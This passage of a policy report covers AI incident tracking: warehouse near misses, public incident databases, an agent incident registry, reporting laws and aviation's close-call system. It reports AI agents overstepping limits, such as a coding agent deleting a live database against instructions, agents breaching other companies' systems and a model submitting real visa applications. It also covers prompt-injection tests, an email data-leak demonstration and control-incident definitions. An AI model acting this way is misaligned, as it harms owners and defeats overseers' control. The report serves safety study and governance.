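A company should therefore start with the injury it fears and identify the events that could lead to it. In the forklift death, an obstacle stopped the vehicle, a worker reached under the raised forks without pressing the emergency stop, and the vehicle restarted when the obstacle was gone. A near miss with the same mechanism is a restart while someone is within reach of the forks. The vehicle can't log all of these near misses, because its sensor didn't cover the place where the worker was, but it can log every restart that follows an obstacle alarm without an emergency stop. Most of those restarts endanger nobody, but counting them would show how often people skip the emergency stop, which would have saved the worker. A camera could check a sample for people under the forks.

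Restarts are harder to log than hard braking, but they deserve the extra effort because a fleet's driving data could look excellent while the people who unjam its robots take the greatest risks. *Identifying human-robot interaction (HRI) incident archetypes* sorts 303 accident reports into seven types, and unexpected activation accounts for more than 60 per cent of the reports. In Layne's study, 24 of the 41 deaths occurred during maintenance, often while someone was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault.

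Even a count of well-chosen near misses can mislead if a fix changes how often they end in injury. Suppose a warehouse has 1,000 close passes a year and 1 per cent of them, or ten, injure someone. New routing halves the close passes to 500, but the robots now travel faster and 3 per cent of the passes cause injury, so injuries rise to 15. Recording the robot's speed and its distance from the person at each close pass would reveal much of this change long before the injury count did.

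Reporting can change as well. If workers stop reporting half of their near misses, 68 reports are enough to make the drop look like a successful fix. A company therefore needs to know what share of near misses it hears about, and other industries have shown how to estimate this. Wei and Heim cite a study which estimated that 91 per cent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported to the US regulator.

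A warehouse can estimate its total number of near misses by comparing two independent sources. In the earlier invented example, workers reported 30 near misses and cameras captured 30. Suppose nine appear in both sets, so the cameras caught 30 per cent of those the workers reported. If the cameras caught the same share of all near misses, the total is $30/0.3=100$. The estimate will be too low if the cameras are in the aisles where workers already report the most, so some should go where workers haven't reported any. Repeating the estimate after a fix lets the company distinguish a fall in near misses from a fall in reporting.

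## What public incident databases can and cannot show

A company with a few hundred robots may go years without a serious failure of its own, so it has good reason to study other companies' failures. Several public databases collect these. The databases can show how AI systems have failed, which is often all a company needs to write a test, but they can't show failure rates.

### How an event becomes an entry

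Most entries begin as news stories. Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide whether to accept it. They group all reports of one event under a single incident number. To spot events already on file, they use software that finds the most similar existing incident.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* uses software to collect news articles and group those about the same event. AI then labels each event an incident or a hazard and writes out the reason.

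*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) compares these collections with AIAAIC, a hand-curated repository that also covers controversies, and MIT's AI Incident Tracker, which adds its own labels to the AI Incident Database's entries.

| Collection | Source | What one entry covers | Who classifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Submitted reports, mostly news | One event and all its reports | Editors and software |
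| OECD monitor | News articles | An incident or a hazard | Software |
| AIAAIC | Public sources | An incident or a controversy | Curators |
| MIT tracker | AI Incident Database | An incident from that database | Software |

The MIT tracker takes its incidents from the AI Incident Database, so adding the two totals counts the same incidents twice. Its labels also call for caution, since the AI Incident Database reported that the classification tool's severity ratings sometimes differed widely from those of human reviewers, partly because the original reports contained so little information.

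The AI Incident Database held 1,366 incidents from 5,499 reports in March 2026, about four reports per incident, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026). A full copy of the database from 27 July contained 1,597 incidents. By 27 November, incident numbers on its *Large language model developers* page had reached at least 1836, though these numbers are only a rough guide to the total. The OECD monitor listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards on 3 December.

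The OECD's total is more than ten times as large partly because it counts warnings about AI as hazards. Six of the first nine entries for 2 December were hazards, including statements by a Swiss financial regulator, the Greek prime minister and Elon Musk about what AI might do. The same category includes an attack on Greek ministries, listed a day earlier, that defenders stopped in time. A safety engineer could learn something from that attack but not from Musk's warning about human extinction.

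The monitor also contains many duplicates. Mengesha and colleagues searched it for US cases from 2025 in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 77 matching entries. After they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem, three individual cases remained.

The OECD monitor can list an event within a day or so. The AI Incident Database's delay is less predictable. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the 148 incidents the database added from May to July 2026, with the dates of the events. The database took less than four weeks to add a robotaxi that caught fire after driving over a firework on 4 July. Another entry was a patient's stroke during sinus surgery three years earlier, which a lawsuit or other complaint linked to an AI navigation system. In September the database added a news story from October 2022 about a Kansas police officer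 who had tracked his estranged wife with licence-plate readers.

### What a rising count can mean

An editor's interests can affect which incidents are counted. At least 15 of the 148 new incidents concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton, the editor, had noticed reports of manipulated election videos there and searched the local press for earlier cases. The search added events that international media had ignored, but Kosovo's share of the new entries is not a reliable estimate of its share of AI incidents worldwide. Other small countries may have as many cases but no editor looking for them.

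Mengesha and colleagues note that databases built on news contain too many sudden, dramatic events reported in English and too few slow or diffuse harms. A robotaxi on a flooded road is more likely to make the news than a warehouse worker's sore wrist. These databases also don't receive the confidential reports that some laws require companies to send to authorities.

Even a complete count of incidents would not show whether AI was becoming more dangerous, because it would not include exposure, or how much people used AI. Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate how often people in the US sought support from chatbots over self-harm or suicidal thoughts. They combined OpenAI's published figures with estimates of how many people used chatbots.

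| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations of this kind | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% |

On these estimates, the number of harmful responses rose by about two thirds while the rate per conversation nearly halved. The figures are rough because they are based on the assumption that other companies' chatbots behave like OpenAI's. After allowing for uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues found only a 59 per cent probability that use had grown while harm per use had fallen. Still, a database of news stories could not have shown whether the total and the rate were moving in opposite directions.

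### Few cases from factories and warehouses

The share of incidents from factories, logistics and services can't be established reliably. The AI Incident Database has optional labels for the sector and cause of a failure, but Krawczyk and colleagues found that editors fill them in inconsistently. Most entries have only basic facts such as the date, the system, the organisation that used it and the people harmed.

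The summer batch gives a rough count of incidents involving physical machines. Atherton places 18 of the 148 incidents, or 12 per cent, under physical-world autonomy and robotics. At least nine of these involve robotaxis and at least two involve delivery robots. Atherton's summary of the group also mentions humanoid robots, driver assistance and autonomous vessels, but no factory or warehouse robots. Service failures are harder to count because they are scattered across the other groups. In one, a Meta customer-support bot reportedly helped people take over Instagram accounts.

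A low share is weak evidence that factories are safe. Most of the robot injuries in the Ohio claims were too minor for a newspaper to cover, and similar injuries caused by a learned system would be just as unlikely to make the news.

### Four incidents in company filings

Listed companies have to tell investors about important events, so their filings might fill some of the gaps. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, tested this with the July copy of the AI Incident Database. They matched 307 of the 1,389 incidents dated from 2019 to 2026 to 21 companies listed in the United States. Most of the others involved private companies, organisations they could not identify with confidence, or people and groups that weren't identifiable firms.

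For each match, they searched the company's annual, quarterly and current reports from the following 12 months.

| Closest disclosure in the filings | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a related lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only general language about the technology or type of harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

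When they rechecked the three legal cases, they moved one into the top row. The general language was often only loosely relevant. It covered both the technology and the type of harm in 84 of the 278 cases, and only one of the two in the rest.

The search probably missed few substantive disclosures. Chincholikar and Chawla read all the relevant filings for 40 of the incidents without one and found none that the search had missed. A bigger limitation is that Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft account for 78 per cent of the sample. But even when the five companies with the most incidents are excluded, 92.5 per cent of the remaining cases had no substantive disclosure.

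The result doesn't show that companies broke the law. They have to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and one bad chatbot answer rarely affects the finances of a company as large as Alphabet. The few disclosed cases tended to involve large costs or formal legal action. Zillow, a property company, reported an impact of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million for its driverless-car unit, Cruise. US rules have a dedicated reporting item for important cybersecurity incidents but had none for AI incidents during the study.

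For a safety engineer, the filings are a poor substitute for a failure report. They also cover only events that were already public, so the study can't show how many incidents companies kept private.

### How the Agent Incident Registry checks its records

Kumar and colleagues built their registry to record how software agents fail, which general databases often leave out. It also covers some driverless vehicles and other autonomous machines. They searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records, academic demonstrations and other incident databases, and collected 602 candidates. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records of events disclosed from 2022 to early September 2026.

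Each record must have a working source and a word-for-word quotation that supports it. The team set aside another 52 leads because they could not retrieve a source. One curator made or settled the initial labels, and a second person, who could see those labels, checked all 487 records. Seeing the labels makes it easier to catch slips but harder to disagree, so Kumar and colleagues give no figure for agreement between reviewers. They also point out that a quotation proves only that a source made a claim, not that every detail is true. Their employer sells security products for agents, which gives it a commercial interest in what the registry contains.

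The registry separates realised harm from demonstrations that harm is possible. In July 2025, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions not to change anything, which counts as realised harm. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a crafted email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak data. Kumar and colleagues class this as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer.

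### Why 24 per cent is not a failure rate

The registry's main group has 336 records in which a generative AI system took the action itself. Of these, 81 (24 per cent) involved realised harm. This percentage mostly depends on how the events became public, so it does not show how often agents cause harm.

| How the event became public | Records | With realised harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 56 | 44 | 79% |
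| Failure with no attacker | 38 | 34 | 89% |
| Security flaw disclosed by its finder or the vendor | 164 | 2 | 1% |
| Research demonstration | 78 | 1 | 1% |
| All | 336 | 81 | 24% |

The share of records with realised harm depends heavily on who publishes. If researchers published another 336 harmless demonstrations, the share would fall to 12 per cent even if no agent had become safer. One independent research site supplied 75 of the existing 336 records, none with realised harm. Leaving those out raises the share to 31 per cent, and leaving out the ten largest sources raises it to 40 per cent.

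Calculating a failure rate would also require the number of tasks that agents carried out, which public disclosures don't contain. Even the 89 per cent in the second row mainly reflects which failures get published. Only four of those 38 failures did no harm, but near misses are probably far more common than harm. An owner whose agent nearly deletes a database has little reason to tell anyone.

The same problem affects comparisons within the registry. In the main group, realised harm appears in 8 per cent of records for assistants and 54 per cent of those for fully autonomous systems. But 76 of the 83 assistant records are demonstrations or disclosed flaws, compared with 26 of the 59 for autonomous systems. When Kumar and colleagues used the full registry and gave every level of autonomy the same mix of disclosure types, the share of records with realised harm ranged only from 34 to 45 per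 cent. More autonomy may still increase the risk, but these records can't show whether it does.

### Failures without an attacker

The registry is more useful for finding what existing tests leave out. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases published in 2024. InjecAgent tests for indirect prompt injection, in which an agent uses a tool to fetch text that contains an attacker's instruction. Each case combines one of 17 tools with one of 62 attacks, and the agent fails if it follows the instruction.

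All 1,054 InjecAgent test cases involve an attacker. The registry contains 92 failures without one, 87 of which did real harm. In some, agents ran destructive commands or published things without being asked. An agent could pass every InjecAgent case and still delete its owner's files. The AI Incident Database lists two recent cases in which an OpenAI coding agent reportedly did this kind of damage, once to a founder's home directory and once to an engineer's production database.

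The figure of 92 somewhat overstates the gap because InjecAgent tests only software agents. Subtracting the registry's groups from one another shows that 44 of the 92 failures involved vehicles and other physical machines. In another ten, the agent did not take the harmful action itself. The remaining 38 were failures by generative agents with no attacker, and InjecAgent's 1,054 cases include none of that kind. InjecAgent was not designed to test for accidents, so a developer that relied on it alone would miss them.

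The number of records is a poor guide to which tests to write first. A type of failure may be common in the registry because it makes a good story or because one research group looks for it.

### From someone else's failure to a test

A developer can find which of these cases are relevant, recreate the mechanism of each failure in a test, run the test on its own system and record the result.

Searching an incident database by company or model name works badly, because a popular model appears in incidents unrelated to a particular use, and a relevant failure may involve a different model. Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton (2026) recommend comparing the systems' purposes instead in *Matching Incidents to Use Cases*. They describe a method from Trustible, an AI governance company, that uses AI to write a short statement of purpose for the system in each incident and for each of a customer's systems,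 then finds the closest matches. Incident coverage depends on media and academic attention, so a search with no matches doesn't mean there is no risk.

On 22 March 2026, a Serve Robotics delivery robot in Chicago crashed into a bus shelter, reportedly because it failed to detect the glass. Two days later, a delivery robot from another company, Coco, also crashed into a bus shelter in the city. A warehouse engineer who searched the database for "warehouse robot" would find neither crash, but a search for machines that carry goods around people could find both. Laser scanners can miss glass because their beams pass through it, so the Serve crash suggests a test: the engineer could put a glass door and a clear plastic curtain in the warehouse robot's path under different lighting. Both crashes were added to the database in May or later, too late to help Coco prevent its crash, but the engineer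 could still use them.

The test has to recreate the conditions that allowed the failure. For the Replit case, engineers could give their agent a copy of a database, the permissions it has in real use, an instruction to change nothing, and a task that is easier to finish by breaking that instruction. The test should check the database itself afterwards, since the agent's account of what it did may be wrong. Kumar and colleagues suggest varying the workload, the state of the system, the permissions and the means of recovery. Varying permissions is especially important because the level of access that the agent's tools had is unknown for all 487 records in the registry. The sources for 390 of those records also don't report how the safeguards performed.

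One run without a deletion is weak evidence that the agent is safe. To show that it deletes data in fewer than 1 in 200 such situations, engineers need about 600 runs without a deletion, by the same $3/n$ rule as for robot-hours. Software tests have an advantage over waiting for accidents because engineers can create a rare situation as often as they like. These tests measure the failure rate in that situation. To estimate the rate in ordinary use, engineers also need to know how often the situation arises.

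The record should let someone else repeat the test and calculate how long the lesson took. Here is an invented example.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Public case | Coding agent deleted a live database, July 2025 |
| Mechanism | Destructive command without approval; no attacker |
| System tested | Versions of the model and instructions; permissions in force |
| First result | 12 deletions in 600 runs |
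| Change | Deletions now need a person's approval |
| Second result | 0 deletions in 600 runs |
| Dates | Case became public; test first ran; change went into service |

The team can then keep the case as a regression test. A first result of zero is also worth recording, along with the number of runs, because a later model may behave differently.

### Do developers use the databases this way?

There is little public evidence that developers change their products because of entries in incident databases. McGregor (2026), who founded the AI Incident Database, writes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that companies and governments were meant to build a shared network of incident data, but that after eight years it has not developed as hoped. McGregor also says that the database and its research have helped thousands of people build better and safer systems, but gives no example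 of a product that a developer changed because of an entry.

The main obstacle McGregor describes is legal. If someone sues over a harmful product, the court can make the company hand over its internal records, and a frank account of what went wrong would help the plaintiff. The risk grew in March 2026, when a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction while about two thousand similar lawsuits were pending. Many companies instead collect what McGregor calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints and bug reports, which can serve some of the same purposes without describing anything as a harm.

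McGregor advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements in a way that doesn't add to the company's liability. An engineer might then receive the requirement "the robot must stop for glass panels" without an account of the crash. This could preserve the lesson, but it could also remove details that a good test needs, such as the lighting or the robot's speed. McGregor was still working on how to design such a process in June 2026.

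Other evidence covers only the early steps. Kornilova and colleagues show that Trustible can match incidents to its customers' systems, but not that any customer then wrote a test or changed anything. (Trustible sponsors the database, and Kornilova works there.) Kumar and colleagues say they are using their registry to generate test scenarios, but they report no results from those tests. In a survey by Mengesha and colleagues, 80 per cent of 44 respondents said they would use the team's methods for tracking harm, but this does not show that they did.

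Developers may be doing more than they publish, since the legal risks that discourage them from sharing incidents also discourage them from describing what they learned. Anthropic's search of its cybersecurity tests in July 2026 shows that a company can act quickly on another company's failure, but OpenAI's own announcement prompted that search, not a database entry.

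## Reporting incidents and near misses to authorities

A company may have to report a failure to an authority even if it never publishes the failure. The main AI reporting duties apply to developers of the most powerful models, providers of "high-risk" systems in the European Union, and makers and operators of automated vehicles in the United States. Nearly all of these duties begin only after harm has occurred, so outsiders learn of few near misses.

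### Five reporting duties

| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Near misses | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | "Serious incident" | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, otherwise 15 | No | No routine publication |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers of the most powerful models | "Serious incident" | Without undue delay | No | No routine publication |
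| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Only some deception by a model | Yearly anonymised summary, from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Frontier developers | California's definition | 72 hours | As in California | Yearly report by a state office |
| US order on automated-vehicle crashes | 106 named companies | Crash on a public road | 5 days, or the 15th of the next month | No | Most of each report, monthly |

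Under the European definition set out by Sidhu and colleagues, a serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Under the EU AI Act's original timetable, the rules for most high-risk systems were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Providers should confirm the start date for their type of system before relying on the deadlines in the table.

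California's law covers "frontier" developers, which train models with exceptionally large amounts of computing power. It lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk causes harm (the law sets the bar at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident)
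- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

Only the fourth can apply before anyone is hurt. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), a similar Illinois law with a 72-hour deadline also takes effect at the start of 2027.

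The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, issued the crash order. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains the current version, which took effect in June 2025. It covers driverless systems and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a person watches the road. A company must report a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. The five-day deadline applies if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag opened, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other unprotected road user was hit. For driverless vehicles, the deadline also applies if a vehicle had to be towed, and companies report less serious crashes monthly.

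The 2025 amendment removed a one-day reporting deadline and most duplicate reports. It also ended the reporting requirement for many crashes in which another vehicle hit a stationary driverless car and did less than $1,000 of damage.

The public can download the crash reports, but gaps in the data limit what others can learn from them. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, companies may ask to keep three fields confidential: the version of the automation, whether the vehicle was in conditions it was designed for, and the description of what happened. An engineer at another company would need all three to recreate the failure. The published crash dates give only the month and year, so an outsider can't measure a loop time in days. Companies don't have to report mileage, so no one can calculate a crash rate from these data alone. A manufacturer with good telemetry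 may also appear to have more crashes than one that hears about them only when an owner complains.

### An injury, a near miss and a bad answer

The following three events are invented, but each could happen in Europe or the United States. In the first, the warehouse robot hits the crouching worker and breaks her leg, and a hospital admits her. In the second, the original near miss, the robot stops a hand's breadth away from her. In the third, a retailer's chatbot, built on a frontier developer's model, tells a customer that two cleaning products are safe to mix, and the fumes put the customer in hospital.

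| Rule | Broken leg | Near miss | Chatbot's bad answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | Yes, within 15 days, if the robot's AI is high-risk and the rules already apply to it | No | Probably not, since a shopping chatbot is seldom high-risk |
| EU, general-purpose models | No, unless the robot uses such a model | No | Possibly, if the model's developer learns of it |
| California and New York | No | No | Almost certainly not |
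| US crash order | No, because a warehouse is not a public road | No | No |

In the United States, the employer would have to report the broken leg as a workplace injury, but no AI rule in the table would require the robot's developer to report it. The chatbot's developer may never learn about its case, because the retailer has the conversation and the customer may not know which company made the model. None of the five rules requires a report of the near miss, although it had the same cause as the broken leg.

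### Reporting before the cause is known

These deadlines generally start when the company learns of a failure, so they don't shorten delays in detection, such as the two months or more that Anthropic took to discover its model's false police tip.

Reporting deadlines can also expire before the company knows the cause. In the warehouse timetable, somebody flags the late braking on day 5, and investigators can name the cause on day 28. Counted from day 5, a five-day deadline would fall on day 10 and a 15-day deadline on day 20. The company can use the first report to warn an authority that something is wrong, but it would have to explain the cause in a later one.

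NHTSA expects companies to update only 9 per cent of their five-day reports on driver assistance and 4 per cent of those on driverless vehicles. A company must update a report if it receives materially new information about certain listed details. The list includes the airbags and the damage but has no separate entry for the cause or the fix. NHTSA tracks fixes through its recall system, which handled Waymo's recall over school buses.

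Early reports are useful even if some turn out to be wrong. NHTSA's reporting deadline runs from when a company hears an allegation, even an unverified one, because the agency wants reports while the evidence is fresh. By contrast, Fischer and Presta report that after one of OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, the company waited a month to tell the Australian government and then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation.

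### Where the Hugging Face breach fell

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI notified the EU of the breach. California officials said it did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation.

Whether EU law required reporting the breach is disputed. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, argues that the breach was reportable but that future ones may not be. Fischer and Presta point out that the breach killed or injured nobody and arguably caused none of the other listed harms. Serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches under Commission guidance, but that guidance isn't binding. The EU's AI Office nevertheless judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient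 and opened an investigation.

A model's breach of another company's systems is a serious warning about what the model might do next, but most of these rules depend on how much damage the breach caused. Fischer and Presta conclude that no AI "breakout" so far has clearly met the threshold in the state laws.

### The US guidance on control incidents

Voluntary US guidance from October 2026 starts from what the AI did. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) comes from the US standards agency (NIST), electronic intelligence agency (NSA) and civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA). ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's term for advanced AI.) It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though it may also apply to companies that deploy them.

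The guidance defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the limits or oversight its operator imposed. The actions do not have to harm an outsider. A "control near-miss" is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. An agent's attempt to reach the internet could therefore count as a near miss if a gateway stopped it, whereas the AI Incident Database usually leaves out cases in which a built-in safeguard worked.

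If an agent deletes a database after its operator has forbidden changes, that fits the definition of a control incident, unless the agent did so because an attacker planted an instruction, which the guidance treats as an instructed action. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) gives another example. Anthropic told a model to fill out a practice copy of a US government form, but the practice page failed to load. The model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. None were processed, so a definition based on harm would probably not have covered the episode.

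The late-braking robot would not fit this definition either, because its software was slow to recognise a person but did not take an uninstructed action that bypassed a control.

The guidance has ten practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Before an incident, developers should limit what agents can reach, set up a way to stop them quickly, agree on severity scores, and open a channel for outsiders to report problems. Afterwards they should preserve evidence, find the root cause and strengthen the controls before restarting the agent. The last three practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The guidance does ask developers to work with affected parties,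 but following it is voluntary.

### An unfinished federal process

The US government has been less consistent about what happens to a company that reports. In early October 2026, the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said developers must immediately disclose incidents. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). At its first formal meeting, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a reporting process.

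On 12 November, the task force's staff advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months or longer so that AI companies would report serious incidents, according to an unnamed official in 金融界's *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026). The staff worried that the old standards for taking action discouraged companies from sharing information. *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the task force also discussed how to get critical industries to report attacks carried out with AI. The US law that supports the sharing of cybersecurity information was due to expire in December.

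At the end of November, Fischer and Presta wrote that no federal law clearly required companies to report AI breakouts. The November advice does not change that. It would at most limit action by federal agencies, so a company that reports could still face a private lawsuit or action by a state attorney general.

### How aviation collects close calls

US aviation has dealt with the same problem for fifty years. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an approach clearance and descended too early. All 92 people on board died. A United Airlines crew had made nearly the same mistake six weeks earlier and survived. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning TWA's.

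The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting programme the following year. Pilots distrusted it because the FAA could also suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports, and it still runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the FAA.

Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics send NASA about 100,000 reports a year. Analysts read each report and may call the reporter to ask what happened. They then remove names and other identifying details, and return the date-stamped section of the form bearing the reporter's name as proof of filing. If a report describes a continuing danger, such as a confusing runway sign, NASA alerts the organisation that can fix it. NASA also publishes the anonymised reports in a searchable database and a newsletter.

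The FAA may not use a report to punish the person who sent it. If the FAA learns of the violation in another way, it can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent, the person reported it within ten days, and the FAA has not found that person in violation in the previous five years. The immunity does not cover accidents or crimes. Pilots therefore have good reason to report honest mistakes quickly, but they gain little by reporting deliberate violations.

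### Lessons from nine industries

Wei and Heim examined reporting in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and health care. They compared each system's purpose, who sends and receives reports, which events count and how far a risk must develop before it is reportable, whether reporting is compulsory, who can see the reporter's name, and what happens after a report.

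Wei and Heim conclude that designers of a reporting system should decide its purpose first. A system can help people learn from failures or hold someone responsible for them, but few do both, because the two aims require different designs. People are more willing to report a mistake if the recipient can't fine them, while a regulator that wants to punish negligence needs names and evidence. Wei and Heim suggest that a government with both aims may need two systems.

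NHTSA's order partly contradicts this. The agency can investigate and enforce, yet it expects about 9,600 reports and updates a year, and it says reports on driver-assistance systems have informed numerous investigations. But a crash is hard to hide, and NHTSA can check a company's reports against police records, news stories and drivers' complaints. The company may be the only one that knows about a near miss in a warehouse or an agent's blocked attempt to reach the internet, so trust in the recipient matters more for these events.

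Wei and Heim also recommend several reporting channels, because different people see different parts of a failure. The FAA has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of employees. In the study of wildlife collisions with aircraft, air traffic staff supplied 7 per cent of the reports and added details to another 7 per cent. For AI, the equivalent would be separate channels for developers, the businesses that use their systems, workers and the public, with a way to match reports of the same event.

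### What carries over to AI

The easiest part of the aviation system to copy is having reports go to an agency other than the regulator. The agency receiving AI reports would need to be as independent of politics as of enforcement. It is uncertain whether CAISSI, the NIST centre that helped write the October guidance, has that political independence. Its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

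Removing names from reports will work less well for frontier AI than in aviation. Thousands of pilots could have made a given mistake, but only a few companies train the most capable models, so a description of what a model did may identify its developer. Warehouse workers are much more like pilots because there are many of them at many sites, they fear being disciplined, and they see close calls that don't appear in any log.

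Reports of AI agent failures usually depend on a monitor or an outsider noticing the failure first, because there is no equivalent of the pilot who knows that something went wrong. Alerts may also go out of date quickly. An airport can correct a runway sign once, but a developer such as Cursor may have replaced the model several times before other companies read about its fault. The useful parts of an AI alert are therefore an explanation of how the failure happens and a test for it, with the version number as supporting detail.

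### Candour and lawsuits

A frank report to an authority carries the same legal risk as a frank internal record. Hoefer points out that it could be as useful to a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor as to an engineer trying to prevent the next failure. But readers learn less from a vague report. OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and a vaguer announcement might not have done so.

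Suppose a company weighs whether to volunteer a near miss. On narrow financial grounds it will report only if

$$b>c+pL$$

where $b$ is its own benefit from reporting, $c$ is the cost of preparing the report, $p$ is the chance that someone uses the report against it, and $L$ is the loss if they do. With invented figures of $500 for preparing the report, a 1 per cent chance of trouble and a loss of $10 million, the legal risk costs $100,000, or 200 times as much as the paperwork. Most of the safety benefit goes to other companies and the public, so $b$ may be small.

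A safe harbour reduces $p$ or $L$ by protecting companies from some legal consequences of reporting. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, an early proposal from an AI policy institute, combines this protection with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. A compulsory rule with penalties instead punishes companies for failing to report.

The main objection to safe harbours is that someone hurt by an AI system may lose the evidence needed to win compensation. A company could also gain protection by reporting a fault it has long known about. Limits like those in aviation could address both problems. The law could protect only the report itself, leaving the underlying logs available to a court. It could also deny protection for incidents that caused injury and require companies to report within days of discovering a fault. This would give the most protection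 to near misses, which companies have the least reason to disclose. Some legal risk would remain, because a plaintiff who knew what to ask for could still obtain the logs.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI published its brief in September 2026, before the federal guidance. The table pairs each of its recommendations with the closest existing arrangement.

| Recommendation | Closest existing arrangement |
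|---|---|
| Extend compulsory reporting to near misses | California's clause on deception; the voluntary US guidance |
| Include incidents in training, testing and internal use | The voluntary US guidance |
| Require independent investigation of serious incidents and near misses | METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI allowed |
| Make it easier to tell which agent took an action | None in the five duties |
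| Specify which data developers must preserve | The voluntary US guidance, in general terms |
| Pilot safe harbours for candid, early reports | Aviation; the task force's November advice |
| Make developers plan fixes, check that they make them, and share the lessons | Vehicle recalls, for the fixes |

The recommendations depend on one another. An independent investigator can do little if the developer deleted the traces after 30 days, and near-miss reports will prevent few failures if nobody checks the fixes. The last recommendation matters most for the safety loop, because a company can meet every deadline in the first table and still not fix the fault.

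### Burden and secrecy

Companies object that reporting takes time and exposes confidential information. When NHTSA asked for comments on its order in 2026, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a car industry group, wanted the five-day deadline counted in business days. NHTSA refused, and also rejected a request to drop driver-assistance systems from the order.

Reporting currently takes little time for an industry of this size. NHTSA estimates that each report takes two hours and that about 110 companies spend a total of 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319 under the earlier version of the requirement. That averages about 175 hours per company, or roughly a month of one person's time.

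Reporting near misses would add to the burden on companies, which NHTSA gives as a reason for leaving them out. It expects about 5,425 reportable crashes of driverless vehicles a year. If there were 100 near misses for each crash and each took two hours to report, companies would need another 1.1 million hours a year, the work of more than 500 people. Reporting only a sample would take far less time. If each of the 67 driverless companies reported ten near misses a month, the reports would take about 16,000 hours a year. That would still nearly double the present burden, but NHTSA would have about 8,000 near misses a year to learn from. NHTSA could set the rule for selecting them, to stop companies from choosing cases that make them look good.

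Frontier developers including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have also agreed to share some information privately through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum (Future of Life Institute, 2025). The agreement covers flaws that could compromise safety or security, attempts to gain unauthorised access to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Secrecy may make the companies more candid with each other, but outsiders can't check what they share. The agreement is limited to threats to national security and public safety, so it wouldn't cover a robot that brakes late.

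### Reporting beyond frontier developers

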